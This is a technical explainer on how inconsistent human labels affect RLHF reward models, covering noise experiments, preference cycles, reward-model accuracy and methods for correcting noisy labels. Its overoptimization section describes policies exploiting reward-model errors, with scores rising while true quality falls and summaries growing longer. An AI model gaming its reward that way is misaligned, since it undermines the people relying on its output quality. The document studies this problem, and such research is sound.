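A reward model's training data rarely contain the same pair twice, but the model pools evidence from similar pairs, and similar arithmetic applies. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a version of this result for DPO and related losses, assuming that the prompts form two clusters with opposite preferred answers. A model trained on $N$ comparisons is then almost always right on new prompts, provided the label error rate $e$ stays below one half by a margin proportional to $\sqrt{\log N / N}$. Apart from the logarithm, this again means that $N$ must grow as $1/(1-2e)^2$. More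 diffuse clusters require a wider margin, so noise does more harm where preferences are hard to tell apart.

Smaller gaps also affect the policy, because training balances the score against the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 9 if the gap is 2.2, but only by 2.3 if the gap is 0.85. Random flips therefore act much like a stronger KL penalty. Developers can offset only part of this effect by lowering $\beta$, because flips compress large gaps more than small ones. At $e = 0.25$ the observed share never exceeds 75%, so no gap can exceed 1.1, however bad the worse response is.

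### From agreement rates to error rates

Nobody observes $e$ directly, but an agreement rate $A$ gives an estimate if every comparison has one true answer and all labelers make independent errors at the same rate. Solving the earlier agreement formula for the error rate gives

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

As before, Anthropic's 63% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 25%. In OpenAI's summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers and researchers agreed on 73% of the training comparisons, which implies an error rate of about 16%.

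Data from the same project allow a rough test of these assumptions. Its labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, so the formula gives each an error rate of 17%. On comparisons with enough shared labels, a single labeler also agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority vote of three labelers should raise agreement with the researchers to 78%, and the measured figure was 77%. The two figures are close, but a stable split in taste would have produced the same improvement.

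Converting agreement to a single error rate also ignores differences between labelers and between comparisons. Agreement in the project ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. By the formula, those are error rates of 23% and 8%. When comparisons vary in difficulty, the average error is also higher than the formula gives. In the earlier example, where labelers flip coins on most pairs and agree 63% of the time, the average error is 37%, but the formula gives 25%. The formula also misses errors that labelers share.

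### Experiments with added noise

Researchers measure the effect of inconsistent labels on a trained policy by corrupting a known share of labels that they treat as correct. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for Reddit summaries and for Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. For each task, they trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on the human labels and treated its scores as the truth. They generated eight responses to each prompt with a smaller model, which had 770 million parameters, and grouped them into four pairs. They labeled the pairs with the large reward model, corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels and trained the small model on the result with DPO. They then used the large reward model to measure how often the new policy beat the model it had started from.

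Ten more points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The policy still beat its starting point more than half the time at 45% noise, and fell below half only when the labels were completely random. This roughly matches the table above, where the order of responses is preserved up to 50% noise but the number of comparisons needed rises steeply near that limit.

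Gao and colleagues (2024) compared uniform flips with two kinds of noise that fall mostly on close pairs. They found no significant difference at the same noise rate and concluded that the rate of noise matters rather than its type. But none of the types they tested systematically favors an irrelevant feature such as length, and *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the conclusion extends to such noise. When labels were flipped according to response length, a training loss designed to resist noise did worse than ordinary DPO at flip rates of 20% and above. The 2024 experiment also used the same reward model as labeler and judge, so it could not reveal flaws in that model. And it trained with DPO on a fixed set of responses, so it did not test the search for high scores that occurs in reinforcement learning.

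*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) measured the accuracy of the reward model itself on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Accuracy was 84.3% with no added noise, 80.4% when a quarter of the training labels were arbitrary, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2%, about chance, when all were. An arbitrary choice between two responses is right half the time by luck, so making half the labels arbitrary is equivalent to flipping roughly 25% of them. A systematic shift in the labels did little damage, with accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. This is probably because RewardBench checks only which response scores higher, and a shift in how strongly people prefer a response can leave that order unchanged.

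*RLTHF* studied the errors already present in human labels, rather than artificial noise as in the experiments above. It reversed the 20% to 25% of labels that disagreed with a reward model's predictions, then ran DPO on both the original and the edited datasets. Both trained policies beat the starting model, and the one trained on the edited labels improved more. This suggests that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced, though labels edited to match a model's predictions are also more consistent and therefore easier to learn.

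Incorrect labels also harm training when a checking program assigns the rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of incorrect reference answers rose, with a measurable drop even at 20% to 30%. A reward model can average out an error if similar prompts have correct labels, but an incorrect reference answer rewards the wrong answer every time its problem comes up.

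### Errors that more data does not remove

The derivation assumed one flip rate for all comparisons. Suppose instead that the rate is 10% on 70% of prompts and 60% on the other 30%, where a bad answer sounds confident. The average is still 25%, but on the confident-sounding prompts a true preference of 90% becomes an observed 42%, so the reward model learns the wrong order. More labels of the same kind reinforce this error. Pan and colleagues prove more generally that where the chance of a wrong label is high, the wrong labels dominate training.

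Inconsistent labels aren't always clearly wrong. *CleanRM* (2026) describes annotators who value emotional validation and may prefer a response that is worse by the paper's standard of true preference. Calling their labels noise means deciding that the annotators' standard is wrong.

Labels are easier to interpret when the task has a written reward formula to compare them with. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), people's labels for a simulated robot hand contradicted the task's formula in 60% of the comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another. Occasional mistakes would give a rate well below half, and random guessing would give about half, so the 60% rate suggests that people were judging something other than what the formula measures.

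*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared policies trained on human labels with policies trained on a program's labels. The policies controlled a simulated two-legged walker that had to learn to stand, walk or run, so the experiment did not involve a language model. For the human labels, 50 people judged each pair of movements and the majority decided the label. The program picked whichever movement scored higher under the task's formula. Each policy received ten rounds of feedback, the last at step 190,000 of 500,000. The scores below are fractions of what a policy earned when it trained on the formula directly.

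| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After the first round | Synthetic | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human labels gave better policies than the program's labels at first, when the movements were nearly random. The team attributes this to people being able to record a tie, while the program always chose a side. After the last round, the program's labels gave better policies, even though a chance-corrected measure of agreement between people had risen from about 0.1 to 0.45. Choosing the pairs with the highest agreement didn't help much either. After one round of feedback, policies trained on those pairs scored 0.55, 0.56 and 1.08 on the three tasks, against 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 for randomly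 chosen pairs.

With 50 votes per pair, independent mistakes should mostly cancel out, so they don't explain the later gap well. Metcalf and colleagues think people had trouble telling apart movements that were all close to the goal. People may also have had a different goal in mind, since the policy trained to walk from human labels ran instead, with both feet off the ground. The synthetic labels also had an advantage from the start because they came from the same formula that scored the policies.

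### Preferences that no single score can represent

Some preferences don't fit any set of scores, even if every label is sincere and careful. Suppose three people judge a formal, a brief and a friendly draft of the student's email. The first ranks them formal, brief, friendly; the second brief, friendly, formal; and the third friendly, formal, brief. Two of the three prefer formal to brief, two prefer brief to friendly, and two prefer friendly to formal. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score formal above brief, brief above friendly, and friendly above formal, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three drafts the same score and predicts a 50% split on pairs that divide 67 to 33.

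*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) cites such cycles as a limitation of any single-score method. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that one person can also produce a cycle by judging one comparison on tone and another on length. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. A cycle rules out a perfect reward model, but one cycle among thousands of responses may do little harm, and the theorem does not give the size of the error.

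Groups with different preferences can cause trouble even when the majority's preferences don't form a cycle. Say 55% of people rank the drafts formal, brief, slangy, and the other 45% rank them brief, slangy, formal. A 55% majority prefers the formal draft to each of the others. But everyone prefers brief to slangy, so the brief draft has an average win rate of 72.5%, compared with 55% for the formal one. If the developers compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model orders responses by their average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) recounts from earlier work. The model therefore ranks the brief draft first. That may well be a sensible compromise, but the formal draft would have come first if the developers had left out the slangy one, so the reward depends on which alternatives the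 labelers happened to see.

Pairwise labels also hide how people differ. If labelers split evenly on every pair, they could all be choosing at random, or they could be two equal groups with exactly opposite rankings. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that rankings of three or more responses are necessary to identify the different types of labeler. InstructGPT's labelers did rank several responses at once, but splitting the rankings into separate pairs discards that information unless the developers record which pairs came from the same ranking.

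### How accuracy varies within one reward model

A single accuracy figure can average over comparisons on which a reward model does very well and others on which it does little better than chance. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) repeated OpenAI's summarization project with open models of three sizes and checked their reward models against held-out batches of human labels. The 1-billion-parameter model matched 62.8% of the labels overall, but 50.8% in batch 11 and 77.1% in batch 13. These are averages over four seeds, which differed by only a percentage point or two, so random variation in training doesn't explain the gap.

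A model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the same data, matched 65.3% of the labels in batch 11, so those labels were not purely random and contained a pattern that the small model had missed. The small model may have missed it partly because the text was unfamiliar. The training data included 47 combinations of summary sources, such as a particular model or a human writer, while the validation data included 241. The batches have little documentation, so it is hard to say more.

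Errors in the validation labels also lower these accuracy figures. If a reward model is right with probability $a$ and the labels err independently at rate $e$, the measured accuracy is $e + (1-2e)a$, the same formula as before. The large model's overall measured accuracy was 68.9%, which corresponds to a true accuracy of about 79% if $e = 0.17$.

Labelers also recorded their confidence from 1 to 9. Huang and colleagues took 1 to mean very low confidence and were puzzled that the reward models did so well there:

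| Confidence rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B accuracy | 69.3% | 66.9% | 63.5% | 58.0% | 56.3% | 56.8% | 60.9% | 69.4% |
| 6.9B accuracy | 79.5% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

A scale that runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other would explain the puzzle. The original paper's appendix supports this reading, describing a nine-point scale for how confident labelers were "that summary A is better than summary B (or the converse)". The missing 5 also fits, since the midpoint of such a scale would express no preference. In the example record that Stiennon and colleagues published with the data, the labeler chose summary 1 with a confidence of 8. If the numbering starts at 0, as it does in the paper's loss function, summary 1 is the second summary, and the high rating fits this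 scale. That one record could also fit a one-ended scale, but the released data would show which is right, because on a two-ended scale ratings below 5 should always go with one summary and ratings above 5 with the other.

On this reading, the accuracies follow the pattern the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The large reward model is right about 58% of the time when labelers have a slight preference and 78% when they have a strong one.

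### Overoptimization

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, whereas an accuracy test samples comparisons evenly. A response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and with enough training, the overrated responses can come to dominate the model's output. Overoptimization occurs when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

A small error in the reward model can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose a reward model gives every response the same, correct score, except for one response in a thousand that it overrates by half a point. An accuracy test would hardly detect the flaw. The best policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 0.05$, the KL coefficient in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, it multiplies the odds of an overrated response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Overrated responses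 go from 0.1% of the output to 96%. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the resulting policy has a divergence of only 6.4 from the starting model, while their final policies had divergences of 14 and 18. The flawed responses are also common enough to appear in training, since a run of a million responses, the length of their runs, would produce about a thousand of them even if the policy never changed.

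Inconsistent labels make such flaws in the reward model more likely. Random errors average out only where labels are plentiful. If just three labels cover some type of response, and each is wrong with probability 0.25, the majority is wrong 16% of the time. Out of a hundred types with three labels each, the reward model would misjudge about sixteen, and training would favor the ones it had overrated. A systematic bias has the same effect on every type of response. Pan and colleagues argue on similar grounds that policy training amplifies the reward model's errors.

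Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimization directly. They trained a series of policies against an early reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the results with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Light training improved the summaries. Further training made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with the 1-billion-parameter model ended similarly. They had higher rewards, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

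The summarization project also shows that a reward model can do well on average but worse on a particular kind of comparison. When labelers made small edits to improve summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. The project's policies learned to write longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the largest policy's advantage over supervised training. Some of that length may have been useful, since labelers also valued coverage.

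None of these experiments separates overoptimization caused by label errors from overoptimization that would occur anyway. Even with perfect labels, a reward model is trained on a limited set of responses and can score others wrongly. To measure the effect of label errors, researchers would have to train reward models on clean and corrupted versions of the same labels, then run reinforcement learning against each long enough for overoptimization to appear.

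## How well corrections for inconsistent labels work

To correct inconsistent labels, developers need evidence about which labels to distrust. That evidence can come from a reward model's predictions, an assumed error rate, several people's answers to the same question, or an AI judge. Researchers test these corrections in two main ways. Some flip labels in a dataset they treat as clean, which favors methods that assume the same pattern of errors. Others train on real human labels and evaluate the result with an AI judge, which may be biased.

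### Reversing or dropping suspect labels

Wang and colleagues used their ten reward models, trained on the same HH-RLHF comparisons in different orders, to decide which labels to correct. For each comparison, they subtracted the labeled loser's score from the labeled winner's and averaged the ten differences to get the preference strength. A negative value means that the models, on average, scored the labeled loser higher. The comparison in which the study advice was labeled the loser has a strength of −5.86, and the one between the two running questions has a strength of 0.0027.

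The team then sorted the comparisons by strength, divided them into ten groups and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the bottom 20% did worse than chance on held-out labels, and those trained on the next 20% did about as well as chance. Reversing the labels in the bottom 20% made those comparisons about as useful as ordinary ones.

This does not prove that the reversed labels were wrong. The ten models had learned the majority pattern, so the bottom groups contain the comparisons that contradict it. A model trained only on those comparisons will learn the opposite pattern and fail on held-out labels, whether the labels were mistakes or a sincere minority view. GPT-4 disagreed with most of the strongly contradicted labels, which is better evidence of error because its judgments came from outside the dataset.

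In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested how the corrections affected the trained policy, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and real labels. GPT-4 judged each corrected version against ordinary RLHF on 100 prompts per category. The table gives the corrected version's wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Correction | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
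|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
| Margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 49–36 |
| Soft labels | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |

The margin version trains the new reward model to produce a larger score gap where the ten models were more confident. The soft-label version replaces each label with a probability computed from the ten models' average score gap, so the new reward model in effect learns to imitate that average. The labeled winner gets a probability of 0.3% in the study example, which almost fully reverses the label, and 50% in the running example.

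The gains were large on harmful prompts and close to zero on helpfulness, where even 24 wins against 16 could easily be chance. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the soft-label version scored 55.3 against 50 for ordinary RLHF. Its answers were also 14% longer, and AI judges often favor longer answers. Overtraining does not seem to have weakened the baseline. Its reward model's accuracy on held-out labels peaked at around 4,500 steps, and the team used the version from the end of the first pass through the data, at about 4,800 steps.

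In the earlier report, training was also more stable with corrected labels. With the ordinary reward model, the policy's divergence from its starting point rose sharply and unevenly late in training, while with corrected labels it rose steadily. The team had removed the KL penalty for this test, so the difference might be smaller in normal use. Both papers print the margin method's loss with the margin outside the logarithm, but it presumably belongs inside, because outside it would have no effect on training.

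Developers can drop the comparisons they trust least instead of reversing their labels. In their experiments with artificial noise, Gao and colleagues kept a comparison only if the large reward model's scores implied a clear enough preference, apparently in either direction. When the noise fell mostly on close pairs, a threshold of 80% improved the policy at every noise rate, even though it removed more than half of the data. When labels were flipped uniformly at random, filtering did not help, because a clear-cut pair was as likely to be mislabeled as a close one. A threshold of 99% left too little data and made the policy worse in every case. The filter also had an unrealistic advantage, since it used the same reward model that defined the correct labels.

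Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, applied a similar filter to the real labels in HH-RLHF. They trained an initial reward model and kept the pairs whose two responses it scored furthest apart. They report that the filtered data produced better policies with three open models, as well as higher "calibrated accuracy". The higher calibrated accuracy is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it is the accuracy implied by the model's own score gaps. A reward model trained on clear-cut pairs may learn larger gaps, which would raise calibrated accuracy even if the model ranked no more pairs correctly.

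Filtering can remove useful comparisons along with many errors. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained on the 10% of comparisons with the strongest preferences was not the best one. Its training loss quickly fell toward zero while its loss on held-out data rose, and the team concluded that it had learned surface patterns. Close comparisons are harder to label, but a reward model learns fine distinctions from them.

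Filtering can also turn a divided opinion into a unanimous one. Suppose 70 of 100 labelers prefer a formal version of the student's email and 30 prefer a brief one. The score gap that best fits these labels is 0.85. If a filter drops the 30 labels because an ensemble sides with the majority, the remaining 70 all agree, and training will increase the gap without limit. Reversing the 30 labels has the same effect. The policy would then learn to write a formal email almost every time, although 30% of the labelers preferred a brief one.

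### Changing the loss

Developers can also keep every label and change how strongly the reward model trusts it. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the labeled winner minus the score of the other response, so that the ordinary loss is $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ and the loss on the reversed label is $\ell(-\Delta)$. Two common changes use an assumed flip rate $e$. Label smoothing mixes in some of the reversed label:

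$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-e)\,\ell(\Delta) + e\,\ell(-\Delta)$$

The unbiased correction subtracts it and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\Delta) - e\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2e}$$

With $e = 0.2$, smoothing gives $0.8\,\ell(\Delta) + 0.2\,\ell(-\Delta)$ and the correction gives $1.33\,\ell(\Delta) - 0.33\,\ell(-\Delta)$. The correction is called unbiased because its average over right and flipped labels equals the clean loss. For example, if the careful label favors response A and the reward model scores A one point higher, the clean loss is 0.313. The corrected loss is −0.020 when the recorded label is right and 1.647 when it is flipped. If 80% of labels are right, the average is $0.8 \times (-0.020) + 0.2 \times 1.647 = 0.313$, the same as the clean loss.

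Smoothing and the unbiased correction change the score gaps in opposite directions. If 90% of careful labels favor A and 20% of labels are then flipped, 74% of the recorded labels favor A. An ordinary reward model learns a gap of 1.05 instead of the true 2.20. Smoothing shrinks the gap further, to 0.59, while the unbiased correction restores it to 2.20. Smoothing mainly keeps the model from becoming too sure of any single label, because a label stops widening the gap once the model gives the recorded winner an 80% chance.

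The correction converts an observed share $p_{\text{obs}}$ into $(p_{\text{obs}} - e)/(1 - 2e)$, where $e$ is the assumed flip rate. It works only if $e$ is close to the true flip rate. The table shows the effect of assuming a rate of 0.2 when the true rate is different. In every row, 90% of careful labels favor A.

| True flip rate | Recorded labels favoring A | Share after correction | Score gap |
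|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 82% | 103% | No finite value |
| 0.15 | 78% | 97% | 3.37 |
| 0.20 | 74% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.30 | 66% | 77% | 1.19 |

A share of 103% is impossible, so the loss has no minimum and training keeps widening the gap. This can also happen when $e$ is correct, because most comparisons have only one label. A large enough model can memorize each label, and the subtracted term then keeps lowering the loss as every gap widens. The correction also becomes more erratic as the flip rate rises. At $e = 0.4$ the two weights are 3 and −2, so chance errors in a few labels can have a large effect.

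Neither method allows for a flip rate that differs between comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a separate rate for each one from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy and the gap between their implied scores. Training alternates between updating this estimate and updating the policy. Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to labels that the policy contradicts, and the new loss reduces that weight. For example, if the policy gives the recorded winner only a 10% chance, the weight is 0.9 under ordinary DPO and 0.21 under the new loss with an estimated flip rate of 0.2. If the estimated flip rate is above one half, the new loss moves the policy toward the opposite label.

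The table compares FA-DPO, the paper's method, with ordinary DPO and with versions of DPO that use smoothing (cDPO) or the unbiased correction (rDPO). The results are for a 1-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the policy's implied scores rank correctly. The win rate is how often an AI judge prefers the policy's responses to those of the supervised starting model.

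| Method | Accuracy: no added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | Win rate: no added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 67.0% | 56.4% | 64.4% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 66.7% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 66.9% | 69.8% |

FA-DPO's accuracy barely falls as more labels are flipped, but the experiment strongly favored it. The researchers chose which labels to flip with a logistic formula based on features of the responses, and FA-DPO estimates the flips with the same type of formula. The match was not perfect, because FA-DPO used only length features in these tests. The other corrections assume a single flip rate for all labels, which the experiment deliberately made untrue. Without added flips, FA-DPO was more accurate than DPO, but its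 win rate was no better.

The win rates are also hard to interpret. Ordinary DPO won more often with 40% of labels flipped than with 20%, although its accuracy had fallen almost to chance. Results for larger models look more orderly. With 40% flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 68.5% of its comparisons when trained with FA-DPO and 56.1% when trained with either DPO or cDPO. These results don't show how well the methods handle ordinary human inconsistency, because UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI system.

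Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, a mathematical way of matching two collections with the smallest total mismatch. It matches the labeled responses with the reward model's predictions. The mismatch is small if the two texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. The method has to match only a set share of the data, so it leaves out the labels with the largest mismatches, which are mostly those that contradict the predictions for similar texts. This assumes that similar responses deserve similar scores. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if the errors follow a regular pattern.

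In the main test of SelectiveRM, researchers flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets that they considered nearly clean. Compared with ordinary training, SelectiveRM lowered the mean squared error on unaltered test labels from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. It improved less on the best of the fifteen competing corrections, which reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Most of the benefit came from leaving out suspect labels. A version that did so without comparing texts reached 0.065 on HelpSteer.

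The team also used the resulting reward models to train policies, for just 20 steps of GRPO. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, an AI judge rated 74.5% of the Qwen2.5-7B policy's answers safe, compared with 72.7% when the policy was trained with an ordinary reward model. The improvement was larger on a set of requests for toxic text, where the share of safe answers rose from 21.7% to 26.8%.

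SelectiveRM needs an estimate of the noise rate to decide how much data to leave out, and Pan and colleagues took theirs from Cleanlab. The doubts about Cleanlab's figures therefore matter here, because with Cleanlab's estimate the method would discard about 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF. Pan and colleagues did not test SelectiveRM on HH-RLHF or SHP, the two datasets where Cleanlab flagged the most labels.

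### Using several labels per comparison

When several people judge the same comparison, developers can estimate who is reliable instead of guessing from the text, but they usually can't measure precisely how opinion is split. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating an even split to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 labels for one pair. Methods that use only a few labels per pair therefore have to pool information across comparisons.

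*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is, using a procedure that statisticians developed in the 1970s. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), assumes that each comparison has one hidden true answer: response A, response B or a tie. For each possible true answer, it records how often each annotator gives each of the three answers. RGPO alternates between estimating the true answers from these tables and updating the tables from those answers until the estimates settle.

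One reliable annotator can outvote two unreliable ones. Suppose ties are impossible and both answers are equally likely in advance. An annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two who are right 60% of the time choose B. The odds in favor of A are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = 4$$

so A has an 80% chance of being the true answer, although a simple majority would have picked B.

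RGPO then drops the estimated ties and gives contested comparisons less weight in training. With the scaling the team chose and equally reliable annotators, a 3–2 split still has more than half the weight of a unanimous comparison (0.51 against 0.88). When the team used weights that fell almost to zero for contested comparisons, the policy did no better than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's.

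The main experiments used real disagreement between labelers. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons labeled by 227 people, and the baseline gave their labels equal weight. With DPO and Llama-3-8B, RGPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6%. With Qwen2.5-7B the gains were smaller, and the Arena-Hard result fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The biggest improvements came with SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't use the frozen reference model. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, SimPO alone lowered Llama's unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 31.6% before training to 12.3%, while SimPO with RGPO lowered it to 25.6%.

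Much of RGPO's effect may come from leaving out unclear comparisons. It classified 29% of MultiPref as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting. But it beat a simpler filter that removed the comparisons annotators felt least confident about. That filter scored 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.2% on Arena-Hard. The HelpSteer2 results are weaker evidence about annotator reliability because that dataset does not identify its annotators. The team treated all the first labels as one person's, all the second labels as another's, and so on. Even in MultiPref, most annotators with the lowest reliability scores had labeled too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

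A more basic objection is that RGPO may treat a minority view as error, because it estimates a person's reliability only from how well their answers match everyone else's. Suppose 70% of annotators like formal emails and 30% like informal ones. The informal group will receive low reliability scores, and because each person has one table for all topics, their votes on factual correctness will also count for less. If someone opposes the estimated answer 80% of the time, RGPO counts their vote for B as evidence for A.

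Huang and colleagues reply that the hidden preference is a statistical summary, not meant to impose a single correct answer. But training still uses it as the correct answer, and the benchmarks do not measure how satisfied the minority is with the resulting model. The same problem arises when most annotators share a bias, such as favoring long responses, because the few who don't share it will look unreliable. Developers could instead model groups of annotators separately, but they would need to know who gave each label and collect enough labels from each group.

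### Combining reward models

Other remedies leave the labels unchanged and try to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. An ensemble contains several reward models, and the policy receives a high reward only if they broadly agree that the response is good. Suppose five models score a response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. The average is 2, but a more conservative rule might take the lowest score, 1, or subtract the standard deviation from the average, which gives 0. A response that only one model overrates then gains little or nothing.

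*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested an ensemble of five small reward models trained on identical data with different seeds, using a larger reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality. Both with clean labels and with 25% of them flipped, cautious rules for combining the five models' scores reduced overoptimization under PPO compared with a single reward model. Adding a small KL penalty to these rules prevented overoptimization without lowering the final quality. This is fairly direct evidence that ensembles limit the damage from random label errors, although the flips were artificial and the measure of quality was itself a model.

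Ensembles do not catch errors that all their members share. If the labels favor longer responses, five models trained on them will all learn to reward length. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but didn't eliminate it, because the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in the seed for fine-tuning.

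In the paper's helpfulness results, a stronger KL penalty improved policies trained with weak reward models far more than a cautious way of combining the models' scores did. The penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. A larger, independent reward model scored the policies. With an ensemble of the smallest reward models and a KL coefficient of 0.025, the policy scored 0.04 when the ensemble averaged its members' scores and 0.24 when it also subtracted their standard deviation. With plain averaging and a KL coefficient of 0.05, the policy scored 1.50.

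Running several full reward models also takes a lot of compute. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes ensembles that need less, because their members share most of a language model and differ only in the last layer or in small sets of added weights. Members that share more of the model probably make more of the same errors.

Disagreement within an ensemble is different from disagreement among people. The scores from Wang and colleagues' ten models had a standard deviation of 0.22 on the two near-identical running questions, compared with 0.75 on the mislabeled study advice. The models consistently scored the running pair as close to a tie. Their scores varied most on comparisons with very strong preferences for or against the label. A developer who used this spread to find questions that divide people would miss many of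 them.

A reward model can instead predict the average and spread of the scores people would give each response. A formal email might get an average of 1 with a wide spread if people differ over it, while a correct answer to a sum might get the same average with almost no spread. The policy could then avoid responses that some people would strongly dislike. But developers can't work out both numbers from labels on one pair of responses. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average difference of 1 with a spread of 1 and an average difference of 2 with a spread of 2 both predict that 84% of labels will favor the better response. Developers need other comparisons involving the same or similar responses to tell these cases apart.

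### Replacing people with AI judges

AI judges avoid some causes of inconsistency, such as fatigue and differences between workers. Lee and colleagues at Google published the original comparison between human labels and this approach, which they called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in 2023. In a summarization task, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to a supervised baseline 71% of the time, and the policy trained on human labels 73% of the time. The two approaches were therefore about equally good on that task, even though the AI judge often disagreed with the human labels. Gao and colleagues list the disagreement rate as 22% for summarization and 28% to 30% for Anthropic's dialogues.

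Errors in the human labels make an AI judge look less accurate than it is, as they do for a reward model. If 17% of the summarization labels are wrong, a judge that agrees with 78% of them is right about 92% of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent of the errors in the labels. But if the judge has learned the same biases that people have, more of the agreement comes from shared mistakes, and its true accuracy is below 92%.

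Like people, AI judges can be inconsistent, especially on close comparisons. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge each of 512 HH-RLHF comparisons 12 times. In the fifth of comparisons where a reward model scored the two responses furthest apart, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times in more than half of cases and matched 83% of the original labels. In the fifth where the scores were closest, it gave the same answer all 12 times in fewer than 40% of cases and matched fewer than half of the labels.

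Developers can make such a judge more consistent by asking it repeatedly and taking a majority vote, but as with people, this also amplifies any bias. A judge that always chose the longer response would never contradict itself, but its labels would be wrong whenever the shorter response was better. The UltraFeedback scoring bug shows that regular, automated labels can be wrong on a large scale.

Written principles and rubrics give the judge more specific questions to answer. With a rubric for the student's email, the judge might check whether the draft apologizes, gives a reason and proposes a new deadline. Judges are likely to agree on these points, and developers can check each answer. But an email could satisfy every item and still sound insincere, and training on the rubric would not teach the policy to prefer a sincere email that satisfies the same items. People who disagree about what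 a courteous email sounds like would also disagree about what to put in the rubric, but once one group has written it, the labels no longer show that disagreement.

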